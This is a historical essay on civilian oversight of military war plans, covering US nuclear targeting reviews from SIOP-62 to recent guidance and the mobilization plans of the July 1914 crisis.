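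The plan aimed 17 weapons year-round at the area around Tiksi, an Arctic airfield where Soviet bombers might land after attacking the United States, even though weather made the base unusable for more than half the year. To stop the Soviets from building tanks, the plan aimed weapons at the tanks, the tank factory, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that supplied the mill with ore, and the mine. An officer explained that the Soviets could rebuild the chain if any part survived. Rebuilding might have been a reasonable concern in a long conventional war, but not after thousands of nuclear explosions.

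Moscow is the standard example of excess. Klinger counted 689 weapons aimed within fifty miles of the city, many of them more powerful than a megaton. Carnegie Endowment (2020), in a review of Kaplan's book, dates this count to the Reagan administration, but in the extracts it is part of the review Cheney ordered.

The circle covers about 7,850 square miles, so the plan allotted about one weapon to every 11 square miles. Eden estimates that a single 300-kiloton weapon would burn at least 40 square miles. The planners expected to lose some weapons on the way, and fire alone would not destroy buried command posts, but 689 weapons were enough to burn the whole area more than three times over.

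The plan assigned 69 of the weapons to a single missile defense site near Sheremetyevo airport. The guidance required near-certain destruction of the site, and SAC's intelligence officers believed that each of its interceptors was very likely to shoot down an incoming warhead. If the interceptors left each warhead with a 10 percent chance of getting through and destroying its target, planners would need 29 warheads to be 95 percent sure of destroying one radar, according to the formula for damage expectancy. The site also had a control center and interceptors.

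In this case the planners were following their orders. Miller's team cut much else from the plan, but at the end of the review it still had 69 warheads aimed at the site. Western inspectors who saw the site after the Cold War found that it could not have stopped even a warhead coming straight at it. Someone checking only whether the plan followed the guidance would have approved all 69, because the mistake was in the intelligence estimate and in the demand for near-certainty.

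An officer on the planning staff in Omaha eventually told Klinger why nobody there had noticed the excess. The planners were not allowed to work out how many weapons the country needed, or whether an attack would be militarily effective. They aimed the weapons they had at the targets on their list, a method General Decker had complained about in 1960. The ban dated from the same year, when the Navy's admirals feared that the Air Force would use the SIOP to control the Navy's weapons and budget. It matches Kent's narrow definition of the plan as an assignment of weapons.

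Most of this comes from the auditors themselves. Burr's account relies on a chapter that Miller contributed to General Butler's memoir, and Kaplan's presents Miller and Klinger as heroes. The records remain secret. But people with different interests supported the general picture at the time. In 1991 a former senior Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*) that the planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole". Butler, who ran SAC and had good reason to defend its work, condemned it more strongly than Miller did.

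### What was cut

The published figures for the cuts are hard to reconcile because they count different things at different times.

| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Skeptic, quoting Kaplan | Weapons required | About 12,000 | 5,888, then 3,500 |
| Los Angeles Times | Soviet-bloc targets | About 8,500 | About 6,500 to 7,500 |
| Kristensen | Targets in the SIOP | About 16,000 in the mid-1980s | About 7,000 in 1991 |
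| Butler | Targets in the SIOP | 12,500 in 1991 | 3,000 in 1994 |

The newspaper's sources said the review had removed well over 1,000 targets, perhaps more than 2,000. About 1,000 of these were in Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops were already leaving. The resulting total is close to the 7,000 given by Kristensen (2001) in *The Matrix of Deterrence*. Butler's figure of 12,500 for the same year does not fit. He may have been counting weapon assignments, since 12,500 is close to the number of weapons, or he may have started from a longer list.

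Kaplan's figures show a much bigger drop, with the number of weapons required falling by half. Both can be true because the reviewers removed targets and also relaxed rules that put four or more weapons on a single important target, where the last weapons add very little.

Miller has confirmed the figure of 5,888. In an essay that Woolf (2023) describes in *A New Touchstone for Discussing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, he wrote that the review determined how many warheads the United States needed and that this informed its position in the START arms control talks. But American and Soviet negotiators had already agreed on a limit of 6,000 warheads at Reykjavik in 1986, so a requirement just below that limit deserves some suspicion. Kaplan writes that the team made compromises and that a stricter review could have cut more.

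Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the review. Kaplan credits Cheney and Miller, and says Joint Staff officers fiercely resisted it until they learned how much SAC had kept from them too. The newspaper reported that military leaders rather than civilians had asked for the review, and that Butler had pushed for it while running strategic plans for the Joint Chiefs. Its military sources may have been claiming credit for their own side. But Miller also praised the cooperation between civilians and target planners, so the resistance probably did not last.

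The end of the Cold War made all of this much easier. The treaty and falling budgets were going to reduce the number of weapons anyway, and by 1991 a general lost little by giving up targets in Bulgaria.

### Butler goes through the targets

General Lee Butler took command of SAC in January 1991, which also made him director of the target planning staff. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalled that he had never had access to the whole war plan until he took command, although his previous job in Washington had included responsibility for the policy that directed it. In that job, he was supposed to help translate the president's wishes into instructions for the planners in Omaha, but he could not check what they had done with those instructions.

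Butler told his planners in the targeting room that he wanted to understand the entire plan, and he set out to examine each of its 12,500 targets in detail. The review took three years, but within three months he considered the plan the "most grotesque and irresponsible war plan" anyone had ever made, though he allowed that the Soviet plan might have been as bad.

He told this story after he had retired and begun campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, which may have made his language harsher. But he had already told Congress in 1991 that he would review every target, and called the work his "sanity check".

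To review 12,500 targets in three years, he would have had to cover about sixteen every working day while also commanding the bombers and missiles. He cannot have studied them all closely, and the list was shrinking during that time. But he had unrestricted access and a staff to answer his questions, and he needed only three months to see that something was badly wrong. A president could have sent a trusted delegate to Omaha for three months.

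Butler could also order the changes himself, which no visitor could do. He said the plan had 3,000 targets by the time he left in 1994.

### The planners' side

The planners were following guidance when they planned to destroy the Soviet Union. In June 1964, when McNamara was secretary of defense, the Joint Staff reviewed the guidance for the SIOP, which included an option to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power" and destroy it as a viable society. The National Security Archive, which obtained the review, sees it as evidence that policymakers continued to accept attacks on this scale. Ten years later Schlesinger, another civilian, signed the requirements for 70 percent of the economy and a damage expectancy of up to 90 percent or more. The planners could meet those figures only with a very large attack.

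Some of their orders were also hard to reconcile. The Carter administration wanted options to strike the Soviet leadership directly, because the Soviets were building underground shelters around Moscow and seemed to expect to survive. Schlesinger, by then out of office, objected that this would "destroy all possibilities of restraint", as reported in *Sandia Labs Historical Video Documents History of U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy*. His objection had merit, because Carter also wanted to be able to hold back and persuade the Soviets to stop, which would require leaders who were still alive to call off the war.

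Participants in the 1973 review had also warned that nobody could attack political leaders or war industry without damaging population centers. A planner told to destroy a headquarters but spare the city around it has to decide where the city ends. The circles Miller discovered were one way to do that, though an honest planner would have told the president how many people lived near the remaining targets.

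The military had also been open about its doubts about limited war. The Joint Chiefs told Kissinger in 1969 that small attacks would weaken the SIOP, and Meyer said in 1973 that the Soviets might not recognize that an attack was limited. These were reasonable arguments, and many civilians agreed with them. If the Chiefs had kept making them directly to the president, he could have overruled the Chiefs or given up on limited war. Instead, presidents ordered limited options, and the planners produced options that were limited in name only.

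Vague guidance explains only part of this, because no reasonable reading of "limited" covers nearly 1,000 missiles. The planners also deliberately withheld information. Burr writes that they thought civilians did not need to know how the military would preserve its ability to launch missiles while under attack, even though Carter and Reagan had both issued orders about it.

### Guidance since 1991

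The limited options eventually became small. By the George W. Bush administration, they ranged from two to 120 weapons, according to Burr's article on limited nuclear war.

Military planners in Omaha also continued to influence policy in Washington. Kristensen studied six force studies and briefings that SAC and its successor, Strategic Command, produced between 1991 and 1996. He found that the force Strategic Command preferred in 1992 essentially became the nation's nuclear posture. He attributes this partly to vague presidential guidance, which leaves experts to decide which weapons and targets it requires. The experts also outlast most administrations, which end after four or eight years.

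Kristensen argues that Bill Clinton's 1997 decision to drop the requirement to win a long nuclear war changed less than it seemed to, because Strategic Command still planned to come out ahead in any nuclear conflict and still wanted the same kinds of forces. The planners returned China to the SIOP in 1998, after a sixteen-year absence.

Barack Obama's officials came closer to repeating Miller's approach. According to James Miller, a senior Pentagon official who took part and was apparently unrelated to the plan's earlier critic, a small group of civilians and officers reviewed the strategy and military requirements before deciding on arms control proposals. In 2009 they concluded that the country could meet its requirements with 1,550 deployed warheads, which became the limit in the New START treaty.

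Obama issued new employment guidance in 2013, and the Pentagon published a short report on it that June. The guidance kept military forces as the main targets and rejected a strategy of deterring enemies with a small force aimed at their cities. James Miller describes a serious discussion among knowledgeable people. In Kaplan's account, as a review from the Arms Control Association puts it, the defense establishment had beaten Obama back. The two accounts differ mostly over whether Obama should have wanted more. Woolf, who analyzed nuclear policy for Congress for over thirty years, observes that the process worked because the participants accepted one another as insiders, and that people with less conventional views have found it less welcoming.

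The unclassified report on Joe Biden's March 2024 guidance, the latest, describes a need to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. A planner could use that need to justify a few more warheads or several hundred, and nobody outside the government can tell which the president meant.

Civilians in the secretary of defense's office now provide the main check on whether the plan follows this guidance. They work with the Joint Staff and Strategic Command while the plan is being written and review it afterwards. Military lawyers also examine whether the attacks are necessary and proportionate and distinguish between military targets and civilians. Congress gets its annual briefing. This is a great improvement on 1980, when nobody had the job of checking the plan. But the descriptions of this process come from people who took part in it, and it is not public how far today's civilians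 check what the names of the options mean in practice, as Miller did when he asked what counted as a city.

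## Changing mobilization plans in the crisis of July 1914

Planners can follow their orders exactly and still produce a war plan that is wrong for a particular crisis. In late July and early August 1914, leaders in five European countries tried to change a mobilization plan or hold part of it back, and some succeeded.

The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with Germany's backing, declared war on it on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Britain was on friendly terms with both but had not promised to fight.

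### Why the trains were hard to redirect

The continental armies consisted mostly of men who had done their military service and gone home. Calling them up meant returning each man to his unit and assembling the units into brigades and larger formations. The National Archives in London explains that guns, horses, fodder, ammunition and supply wagons had to be moved too. More trains then took the assembled army to the frontier.

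According to Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962), a German army corps needed 140 trains, not counting its supplies. With trains running ten minutes apart, one corps would fill a line for more than 23 hours. If that corps left a day late, every corps behind it on the line would also be a day late. The planners could move the corps to another line, but then they had to redo that line's schedule. They also needed the empty wagons back for the next load.

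To send the same army to a different frontier, the staff therefore needed a second complete timetable, with its own routes, unloading stations and food stores. The German General Staff spent about a year preparing each timetable, and a new edition came into force every April. An alternative could be ready in July only if the staff had started on it the year before.

Stopping the trains was simpler than redirecting them. In *War by train timetable*, the historian Ham calls stopping them difficult but "not technically impossible". In his view, the obstacle was that the enemy would send off its own trains once it learned that the other side's had left. A country that then stopped mobilizing halfway could face an enemy that had continued.

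### What the German chancellor did not know

Germany planned to defeat France before turning on Russia, a strategy that built on the ideas of Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until 1906. The plan depended on Germany mobilizing faster than Russia. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that if the Germans waited while the Russians got ready, they would have to divide their army and could not win quickly in the west.

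The German generals did not tell the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, about the plan to attack Liège until around 31 July, although he had known, probably since 1912, that the army intended to march through neutral Belgium. Twelve forts around Liège guarded railways the Germans needed. Surprise was essential, so brigades stationed near the border were to attack before their reservists arrived. They crossed into Belgium on 4 August, the third day of mobilization. Their first assault on the forts failed, but they held the city by 7 August.

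Bethmann could have known the army's route and still badly misjudged how much time he had. Without the attack on Liège, he might have ordered mobilization and kept negotiating for a week or more while trains carried the troops to the frontier. The attack left him about two days. The shorter deadline may have made little difference by 31 July, because Russia was already mobilizing its whole army, but it could have mattered earlier, because Bethmann spent most of July deciding how much risk to take on Austria's behalf.

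### The Kaiser's order of 1 August

Kaiser Wilhelm II signed Germany's mobilization order at about five in the afternoon on 1 August. Minutes later he saw a telegram from his ambassador in London suggesting that Britain would stay neutral, and would guarantee French neutrality, if Germany did not attack France. Delighted, the Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east.

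Moltke refused. In Tuchman's version of the scene, which Chicago Boyz (2018) reproduces, he said, "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He added that the arrangements had taken a year of work and nobody could change them now. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the army that defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

The story comes from Moltke, who wrote it down that November, after the Kaiser had replaced him, so he had reason to present his refusal as a technical necessity. But a telegram the Kaiser sent to King George V that evening, which Weapons and Warfare reproduces, supports him. The Kaiser said that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand the mobilization, and promised to use his troops elsewhere if the British fleet and army guaranteed that France would stay neutral. He had accepted Moltke's answer within hours,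 apparently without asking anyone to check it.

Moltke gave this answer partly because he had no current plan for sending most of the army east. The General Staff had kept one up to date until April 1913, when Moltke dropped it. He expected France to join any war between Germany and Russia, and keeping up a second plan took a great deal of work. His forecast was sensible and proved correct in 1914. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and late that evening the Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked.

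But dropping the eastern plan had also removed the political option of fighting Russia while staying on the defensive against France. The decision to give up that option belonged to the Kaiser and the chancellor. The Kaiser's order suggests that he had either never heard about the change or not understood what it meant.

The Kaiser did manage to hold back one division for a few hours, which was much easier than turning an army around. Bethmann feared that invading Luxembourg would ruin the supposed British offer, so the Kaiser had his staff telephone the division at Trier and order it not to cross the border. Moltke protested that he needed Luxembourg's railways. A small detachment had already crossed and had to be called back. The invasion went ahead the next morning, after the offer had collapsed.

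### Staab's claim that it could have been done

In 1925 Hermann von Staab, a general who had headed the General Staff's railway department, published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"). Using tables and charts, he argued that the railways could have moved four armies from the west to the east. According to Tuchman, he thought the four armies could have arrived by 15 August, with three left to defend the west. She writes that Staab learned only after the war what Moltke had told the Kaiser.

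Staab's claim has much in its favor. He knew the railways, and he showed his calculations so others could check them. The trains carrying the main armies to the frontier were not due to leave until about 6 August, so on the evening of 1 August the staff would not have had to turn around armies already on their way.

Still, Staab was disputing Moltke's account after Moltke had died, and nobody had tried to redirect the trains. Chicago Boyz describes Staab as the officer who would have been responsible for redirecting them, but Wilhelm Groener had taken over the railway department by 1914. Staab had worked on the railways for years, so he had reason to resent the suggestion that they were too inflexible to carry out the Kaiser's order. He was also writing when retired officers were blaming Moltke for losing the war. Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes how several of them, including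 Groener, published histories from 1920 onwards claiming that Schlieffen had left Germany an almost infallible plan and that Moltke had not understood it.

The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, whereas Staab proposed to send a little over half of it in two weeks. Staab could also work on his tables for as long as he liked, while the staff in 1914 would have had a few days. Even if they had succeeded, the troops would have arrived without the food stores and detailed orders that a prepared plan provided.

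Moltke was probably right that he could not send everyone east at once, but wrong if he meant that nothing could be changed. He may not have tried very hard to find a compromise. In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer argues from newly available documents that Germany's leaders consciously risked war to improve their position, and that some of the military wanted "war for war's sake". A general who wanted this war would not have been eager to help the Kaiser call off the attack in the west. The Kaiser needed an answer that evening from a railway officer who did not share Moltke's views.

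### Austria-Hungary's divided army

Austria-Hungary tried to redirect an army. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had known for years that he might have to fight Serbia, Russia or both, so he kept about twelve divisions separate from the forces assigned to each front and could send them to either.

In late July he sent them towards Serbia. On 31 July, with Russia mobilizing, he asked his railway officers whether they could redirect these troops to Galicia, on the Russian front. The officers told him this would cause chaos on the railways. Most of the troops therefore traveled to the Serbian border, got off the trains, and waited until the lines were free. They began leaving for Galicia on 18 August and arrived after the fighting there had started.

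Conrad's plan contained a real alternative, but he had to choose before the trains left, and he chose too early. This supports Moltke's view more than Staab's, although the test is imperfect because Austria-Hungary had worse railways than Germany and its trains were already moving.

### Russia's missing plan

Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. On 24 July Russia's ministers agreed in principle to mobilize only the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had become chief of staff a few months earlier, accepted the plan.

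General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the army's mobilization section, told Yanushkevich that no such plan existed. The staff had prepared two versions of the deployment, one mainly against Austria-Hungary and one mainly against Germany, but both began by calling up the whole army. The Warsaw district bordered both countries, so leaving it out would weaken any attack on Austria-Hungary, while including it would alarm Germany. Many units also drew men and horses from other districts, so a partial call-up would disrupt a full one if Russia needed it a few days later.

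The generals had a motive for saying this, since they thought war with Germany was likely and wanted the whole army ready, but their objection was probably sound. Sazonov had chosen a political signal and assumed the army could send it.

Sazonov's idea of mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary was reasonable as diplomacy. On 27 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, told the British ambassador that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only against Austria-Hungary. Trachtenberg argues that the news of Russia's partial mobilization, which reached Bethmann on 29 July, finally persuaded him that the Russians were not bluffing. At three the next morning, Bethmann demanded that Austria-Hungary accept negotiations, saying that Germany would not let Vienna drag it into a world war. Other historians give more weight to a British warning that had arrived the evening before.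 But if Trachtenberg is right, partial mobilization achieved some of what Sazonov had hoped.

By then Russia had also begun secret preparations that affected its border with Germany. The government approved them on 24 and 25 July so that the army could mobilize faster if the order came. German intelligence noticed the preparations, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's military position was worsening daily. The generals began pressing for German military measures.

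On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II agreed to general mobilization. That evening Dobrorolsky took the order to the central telegraph office in St. Petersburg, where the operators got ready to send it across the empire. At about 9:30 Yanushkevich telephoned and told him to wait, because the Tsar had changed his mind after receiving a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. Around midnight the army sent orders for partial mobilization instead.

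The generals and Sazonov spent much of 30 July trying to persuade the Tsar to restore the order for general mobilization. Sazonov saw him that afternoon, and at about four o'clock the Tsar gave in. Yanushkevich had told Sazonov that once he had the order he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation.

The Tsar had shown that he could stop general mobilization with a single message, provided it arrived before the telegrams went out. Yanushkevich's remark suggests that the army thought the Tsar still controlled mobilization. Yanushkevich was worried that the Tsar would stop it again.

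### Troops that did stay back

On 30 July the French government ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometers from the German border. It wanted to avoid an accidental clash and to convince Britain that France was not the aggressor. Notes from that day's cabinet meeting, which Trachtenberg takes from the historian Robert Doughty, give the reason: "for the sake of public opinion, let the Germans put themselves in the wrong".

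Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, obeyed, although he disliked giving up ground. On 31 July he warned the government that France would lose more ground with each day's delay in calling up reservists. The government ordered general mobilization the next afternoon but kept the ten-kilometer rule in force until 2 August, by which time German patrols had crossed the border.

The order did not interfere with the railway timetable, because it applied to troops already near the frontier and most of the army would get off its trains farther back. Like a withhold in a nuclear plan, the order removed part of the plan without requiring the planners to replace it.

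The British government made a larger cut. Britain had no conscription and only a small professional army, and it planned to send six infantry divisions and a cavalry division to France. On 6 August, two days after Britain entered the war, the cabinet decided to send only four of the six infantry divisions and keep the other two at home in case the Germans landed or there was unrest.

Henry Wilson, the Army's director of military operations, had been working on the plan since 1910 and was angry about the change. It was still easy to carry out, because moving fewer divisions simply required fewer trains and ships. *A fruitful collaboration* explains that the force depended on the railway companies and the Royal Navy to get it to France. Of the other two divisions, one reached France in time to fight at Le Cateau on 26 August, and the other arrived in September.

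The British and French cases show that ministers could overrule their generals after mobilization had begun and still have the rest of the plan go ahead. They do not prove that Moltke could have done what the Kaiser wanted, because neither government tried to send an army somewhere new. Britain could also risk waiting because it had no land border with Germany.

### Did the timetables cause the war?

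The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). In 1969 he published a book called *War by Timetable*. Tuchman similarly wrote that the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

Events in Berlin and St. Petersburg give this argument some support. The Kaiser's chief of staff told him that his order could not be carried out. When Sazonov asked for a partial mobilization, the generals told him it would ruin the full one. In both countries the leaders wanted something the staff had not prepared, and within days the staff's plan went ahead.

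Trachtenberg thinks the timetable argument has always been appealing because it lets the politicians "off the hook". He argues that they understood the risks of mobilizing. The Russians tried to keep their early preparations secret, which they would hardly have done if they thought the preparations were harmless. A Russian document from November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears while the army got ready. On 30 July 1914, the French urged the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them anyway. Governments would not have needed this deception if railway schedules had been forcing their decisions.

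He also points out that the military preparations were a large part of why governments were negotiating. Germany had supported Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia because it thought Russia was bluffing, and it began to look for a settlement only when Russia seemed ready to fight. Without these preparations, the diplomats would have had less reason to compromise, so it is misleading to assume that mobilization cut short a negotiation that would otherwise have succeeded.

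This is a good argument, but it does not refute Taylor's. Trachtenberg accepts that a settlement may have been within reach and that Russia's general mobilization cut the negotiations short. On 31 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out of the war if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin before this could have any effect. A few more days might have mattered a great deal, and the German plan did not allow for them.

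The other contributors to the forum think Trachtenberg is too kind to Germany. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement, because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. He thinks the exact order in which the countries mobilized distracts from this. The historian Stephen Schuker similarly argues that only Germany's governing elite looked for an excuse to strike first. Bethmann said in 1918 that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive.

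Leaders' aims matter because a rigid plan does the most damage when they want to stop and cannot. If they want to go ahead, flexible train schedules will not save the peace. *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, by the political scientist Jack Levy (1986), examines how much of the blame belongs to the plans and treats military routines as a possible cause of war in their own right. In a later article on the July crisis, Levy ranked the outcomes that each government preferred. He thought German leaders most wanted a local war against Serbia, followed by a continental war, then a negotiated peace, and then a world war that included Britain.

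On Levy's ranking, the timetables had little effect on Germany's decisions for most of July. They mattered much more from the evening of 29 July, when Grey's warning made it likely that Britain would fight. German leaders then had reason to settle, but their plan required them to attack Belgium within days of mobilizing, which made a settlement much harder. This ranking is an interpretation, and historians still disagree about what Bethmann wanted. But it explains better than Taylor's phrase why the same leaders took such risks in early July and seemed so trapped at the end of the month.

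### What ministers could have found out

The general danger was known. In 1892, while France and Russia were negotiating their alliance, a French general told Tsar Alexander III that mobilization amounted to a declaration of war, and the Tsar agreed. On 29 July 1914 the German ambassador warned Sazonov that further Russian mobilization would force Germany to mobilize, and that a European war would then be very hard to prevent.

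Sazonov also had an earlier chance to find out that the army had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. In November 1912, at a meeting he attended, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, proposed calling up troops near the Austrian border. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that this could lead to war, and the government dropped the idea. Sazonov then had twenty months to ask the staff what a partial mobilization would involve, and to have one prepared if he thought he might need it.

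After the war, Bethmann wrote that the political leadership had taken no part in drawing up the campaign plan. This was true, though also convenient for him. The General Staff kept the planned attack on Liège secret from almost everyone, so he could not have known to ask about it specifically. But he knew that the army would go through Belgium, and he could have asked on which day of mobilization the first soldiers would cross the border. He could have seen why the answer mattered without understanding railways.

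Moltke might have refused to tell the chancellor which wars the army was ready to fight, because the German constitution put the General Staff under the Kaiser. The Kaiser could have ordered Moltke to report this every spring, and in April 1913 he would have learned that the army was no longer ready for a war mainly against Russia.

Politicians in France and Britain did discuss their war plans beforehand. In February 1912 Joffre asked for permission to move into Belgium at the start of a war. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, refused unless the Germans were clearly about to invade, because France might otherwise lose Britain's support. Joffre had to write his plan within that limit. In August 1911 Wilson explained the British plan, using a large map, to Prime Minister H. H. Asquith and several other ministers. Asquith left out members of the cabinet who would have objected, but he and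 the ministers who attended knew the plan three years before they had to decide how much of the army to send.

The French and British governments wanted changes that were easier to make, so we can't conclude that they succeeded because of these discussions. But Poincaré's refusal shows how much less effort it took for a politician to object two years ahead. He changed where an army would go by saying no at a meeting, before anyone had written the timetable.

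Ministers who asked did not always get an honest answer. In July 1914 Sukhomlinov, the war minister, took a hard line in front of the other ministers while trying, through informal channels, to let Sazonov, the foreign minister, know how weak the army was. Anyone who relied only on what Sukhomlinov said in the meeting would have thought the army was stronger than it was.

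## Changing the nuclear plan in a crisis

On paper, a president in 1961 had more choice than the Kaiser had on 1 August 1914, because SIOP-62 had sixteen options and switching between them didn't require a new timetable. But all sixteen options attacked the same list of targets.

### Sixteen options, one target list

Carl Kaysen set out the options in an annex to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, the White House memorandum of 5 September 1961 in which he criticized the plan. Option 1 launched the alert force immediately. Option 16 launched the entire force after more than 28 hours of preparation. The options in between added whatever bombers and missiles the crews could get ready in the time available.

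| Preparation time | Option | Bombers and missiles ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 874 |
| 6 hours | 7 | 1,394 |
| 14 hours | 13 | 1,842 |
| 28 hours | 15 | 2,244 |
| Longer | 16 | 2,338 |

Strategic Air Command's official history also puts the number of options at sixteen. The briefing prepared for Kennedy that September had fourteen, and the last covered any preparation time over 14 hours. The staff revised the plan constantly, so they may have merged the options with the longest preparation times.

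With more time, the military could attack targets further down the list and send extra weapons to those near the top. A president with a day's warning could therefore do more damage than one with none, but he had no more say over which targets were hit. Unless he was striking first, he also had little choice of option, because that depended on how much warning the enemy gave him.

Kaysen wrote that the plan's actual flexibility came from holding back particular strikes. He quoted General Power's example of four alert-force sorties that would carry eleven weapons to a place whose name censors have removed. Power said SAC could withhold those sorties at any time before the alert force took off, "on a calculated risk basis".

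Larger changes needed advance notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said a president could spare the satellite states' defenses along with their other targets only if the commanders heard early enough to alter their plans. Once he had given the order, there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan". The Chiefs would choose the option after the president had authorized the attack and told them what to withhold. They were supposed to consult the director of the planning staff first, but only "if feasible", even though his staff was the most likely to know how withholding strikes would affect the rest of the attack.

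### Shoup's question about China

General Shoup of the Marine Corps raised the problem before the plan took effect. At a briefing, probably in December 1960, he saw a chart showing that the first attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. He asked Power whether there was an option to leave China out if it was not in the war. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan.

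Burr takes this exchange from Fred Kaplan, who reconstructed it from interviews about two decades later, so the wording may be embellished. But Shoup put the same objection in writing on 11 February 1961. He cited a policy, approved by Eisenhower in 1959, that allowed attacks on China only "as necessary", whereas SIOP-62 had a single target list that made no "distinction" between the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Shoup conceded that the procedures for executing the plan mentioned withholding strikes, but he thought this was too weak and wanted "precise provisions" for withholding them routinely.

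In January, Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting commander in the Atlantic, had also suggested that it might be prudent in some circumstances to withhold attacks on certain targets or to stop the whole attack partway through.

### Why leaving something out weakened the rest

Power's blunt answer had a serious argument behind it. The early strikes would work inward from the border, clearing corridors through the air defenses for later bombers. Kennedy's briefer called this "bomb as you go".

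According to Kaysen's figures, the minimum target list had 2,220 main targets and another 835 air defense sites that had to be hit so that bombers could reach the main targets. The air defense sites made up more than a quarter of the list.

If a president spared a country on the Soviet border, including its defenses, bombers crossing it to reach the Soviet Union would be more likely to be lost. On average, an all-weather aircraft in SIOP-62 had a 63 percent chance of delivering its weapon, so two aircraft had an 86 percent chance of delivering at least one. If flying over those defenses cut each aircraft's chance to 45 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance for the pair would fall to 70 percent. The president would have weakened the attack on the Soviet Union, and nobody would have had time to tell him which targets were now likely to survive. This is probably why SIOP-62 made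 it easy to spare the satellite states but not their defenses.

Redirecting the bombers took a long time. For each sortie, the planners picked a target, studied the defenses, drew a route and estimated the chance of reaching the target. If the chance was too low, they looked for improvements, and if that failed, they tried another aircraft or missile. The commands then wrote detailed flight plans, and a computer checked the arrival times for conflicts. For SIOP-63, the planners began assigning forces to targets in January 1962, and the commands did not return their flight plans until late May.

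The argument was weaker for China, the country Shoup asked about. Most bombers heading for the western Soviet Union had no reason to cross China, so they could hardly have needed corridors there. For SIOP-63, the staff divided its targets into a western list and a far eastern one, and gave the president an explicit option to leave out China. This was about twenty months after Power reportedly said that leaving out China would ruin the plan. Doing so in 1960 would have meant more work for the planners, who had only a few months to write the first edition, but it was not impossible.

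### Kaysen's alternative for Berlin

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by December that would change the status of West Berlin. If the Soviets blocked access to the city, American plans called for increasingly large ground operations to reopen it. Kaysen asked what the United States would do if these failed. SIOP-62's alert force alone would kill an estimated 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 percent. Kaysen doubted that such an attack was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack".

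Kaysen also worried about false alarms. Bombers could take off and fly for about six hours before reaching a line that they could not cross without a further order. If the alarm was false, they could come home, but they would then need about eight hours on the ground before they could leave again. In those first six hours, another 22 percent of the force would have taken off. The aircraft still in reserve might have the wrong targets, because the planners had assumed that the first wave would strike ahead of them. Kaysen feared that officials who knew this would be reluctant to accept that any alarm was false once the bombers were in the air.

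He wanted the military to study a much smaller first strike on the forces that could reach the United States. An annex calculated the number of bombers needed from 88 aim points: 46 at the bombers' home bases, 26 at bases where they would stop on the way to America, and 16 at up to eight missile sites. Attacks on the 26 staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aim points. The annex assumed that 21 bombers could each hit two targets close together. The other 20 targets needed one bomber each, for a total of 41. The United States would send 55 to allow for a quarter of them dropping out on the way.

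The bombers would spread out, fly in low to avoid radar, and drop all the bombs on their initial targets within fifteen minutes. The annex put Soviet deaths at under a million, and probably not much more than 500,000. Most of the American force would stay in reserve, and Washington would tell Khrushchev that his cities were safe as long as he did not attack American ones.

The annex also answered the planners' argument about corridors. It said SIOP-62 needed them partly because it sent so many aircraft that the Soviets would certainly notice. A few dozen aircraft flying low might get past the defenses undetected. An American intelligence estimate in July had found that Soviet air defenses lost most of their effectiveness at low altitude.

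The raid still could have failed badly. The annex assumed that Soviet defenses would not shoot down a single bomber, and it called its allowance for other losses "quite arbitrary". The Soviets might have had missile sites that the Americans did not know about. Even a few megatons on American cities could have killed between 5 and 13 million people. The option of a smaller attack might also have tempted a president to start a nuclear war that he would otherwise have avoided. Kaysen called the outline "crude and sketchy" and used it to argue that the idea deserved proper study. He thought a president who had lost a battle over Berlin might face a choice between a raid like this and SIOP-62.

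General Taylor forwarded the memorandum to General Lemnitzer the next day and asked for comments. On 8 September an officer sent a General Parker a short profile of Kaysen on Joint Chiefs letterhead. It described Kaysen as an economics professor said to have "considerable status and influence". Kaysen had drafted an order for Kennedy or Taylor to send, asking for alternative plans and a progress report by 25 September. The brief record of Kennedy's meeting with Power on 20 September does not mention an alternative plan.

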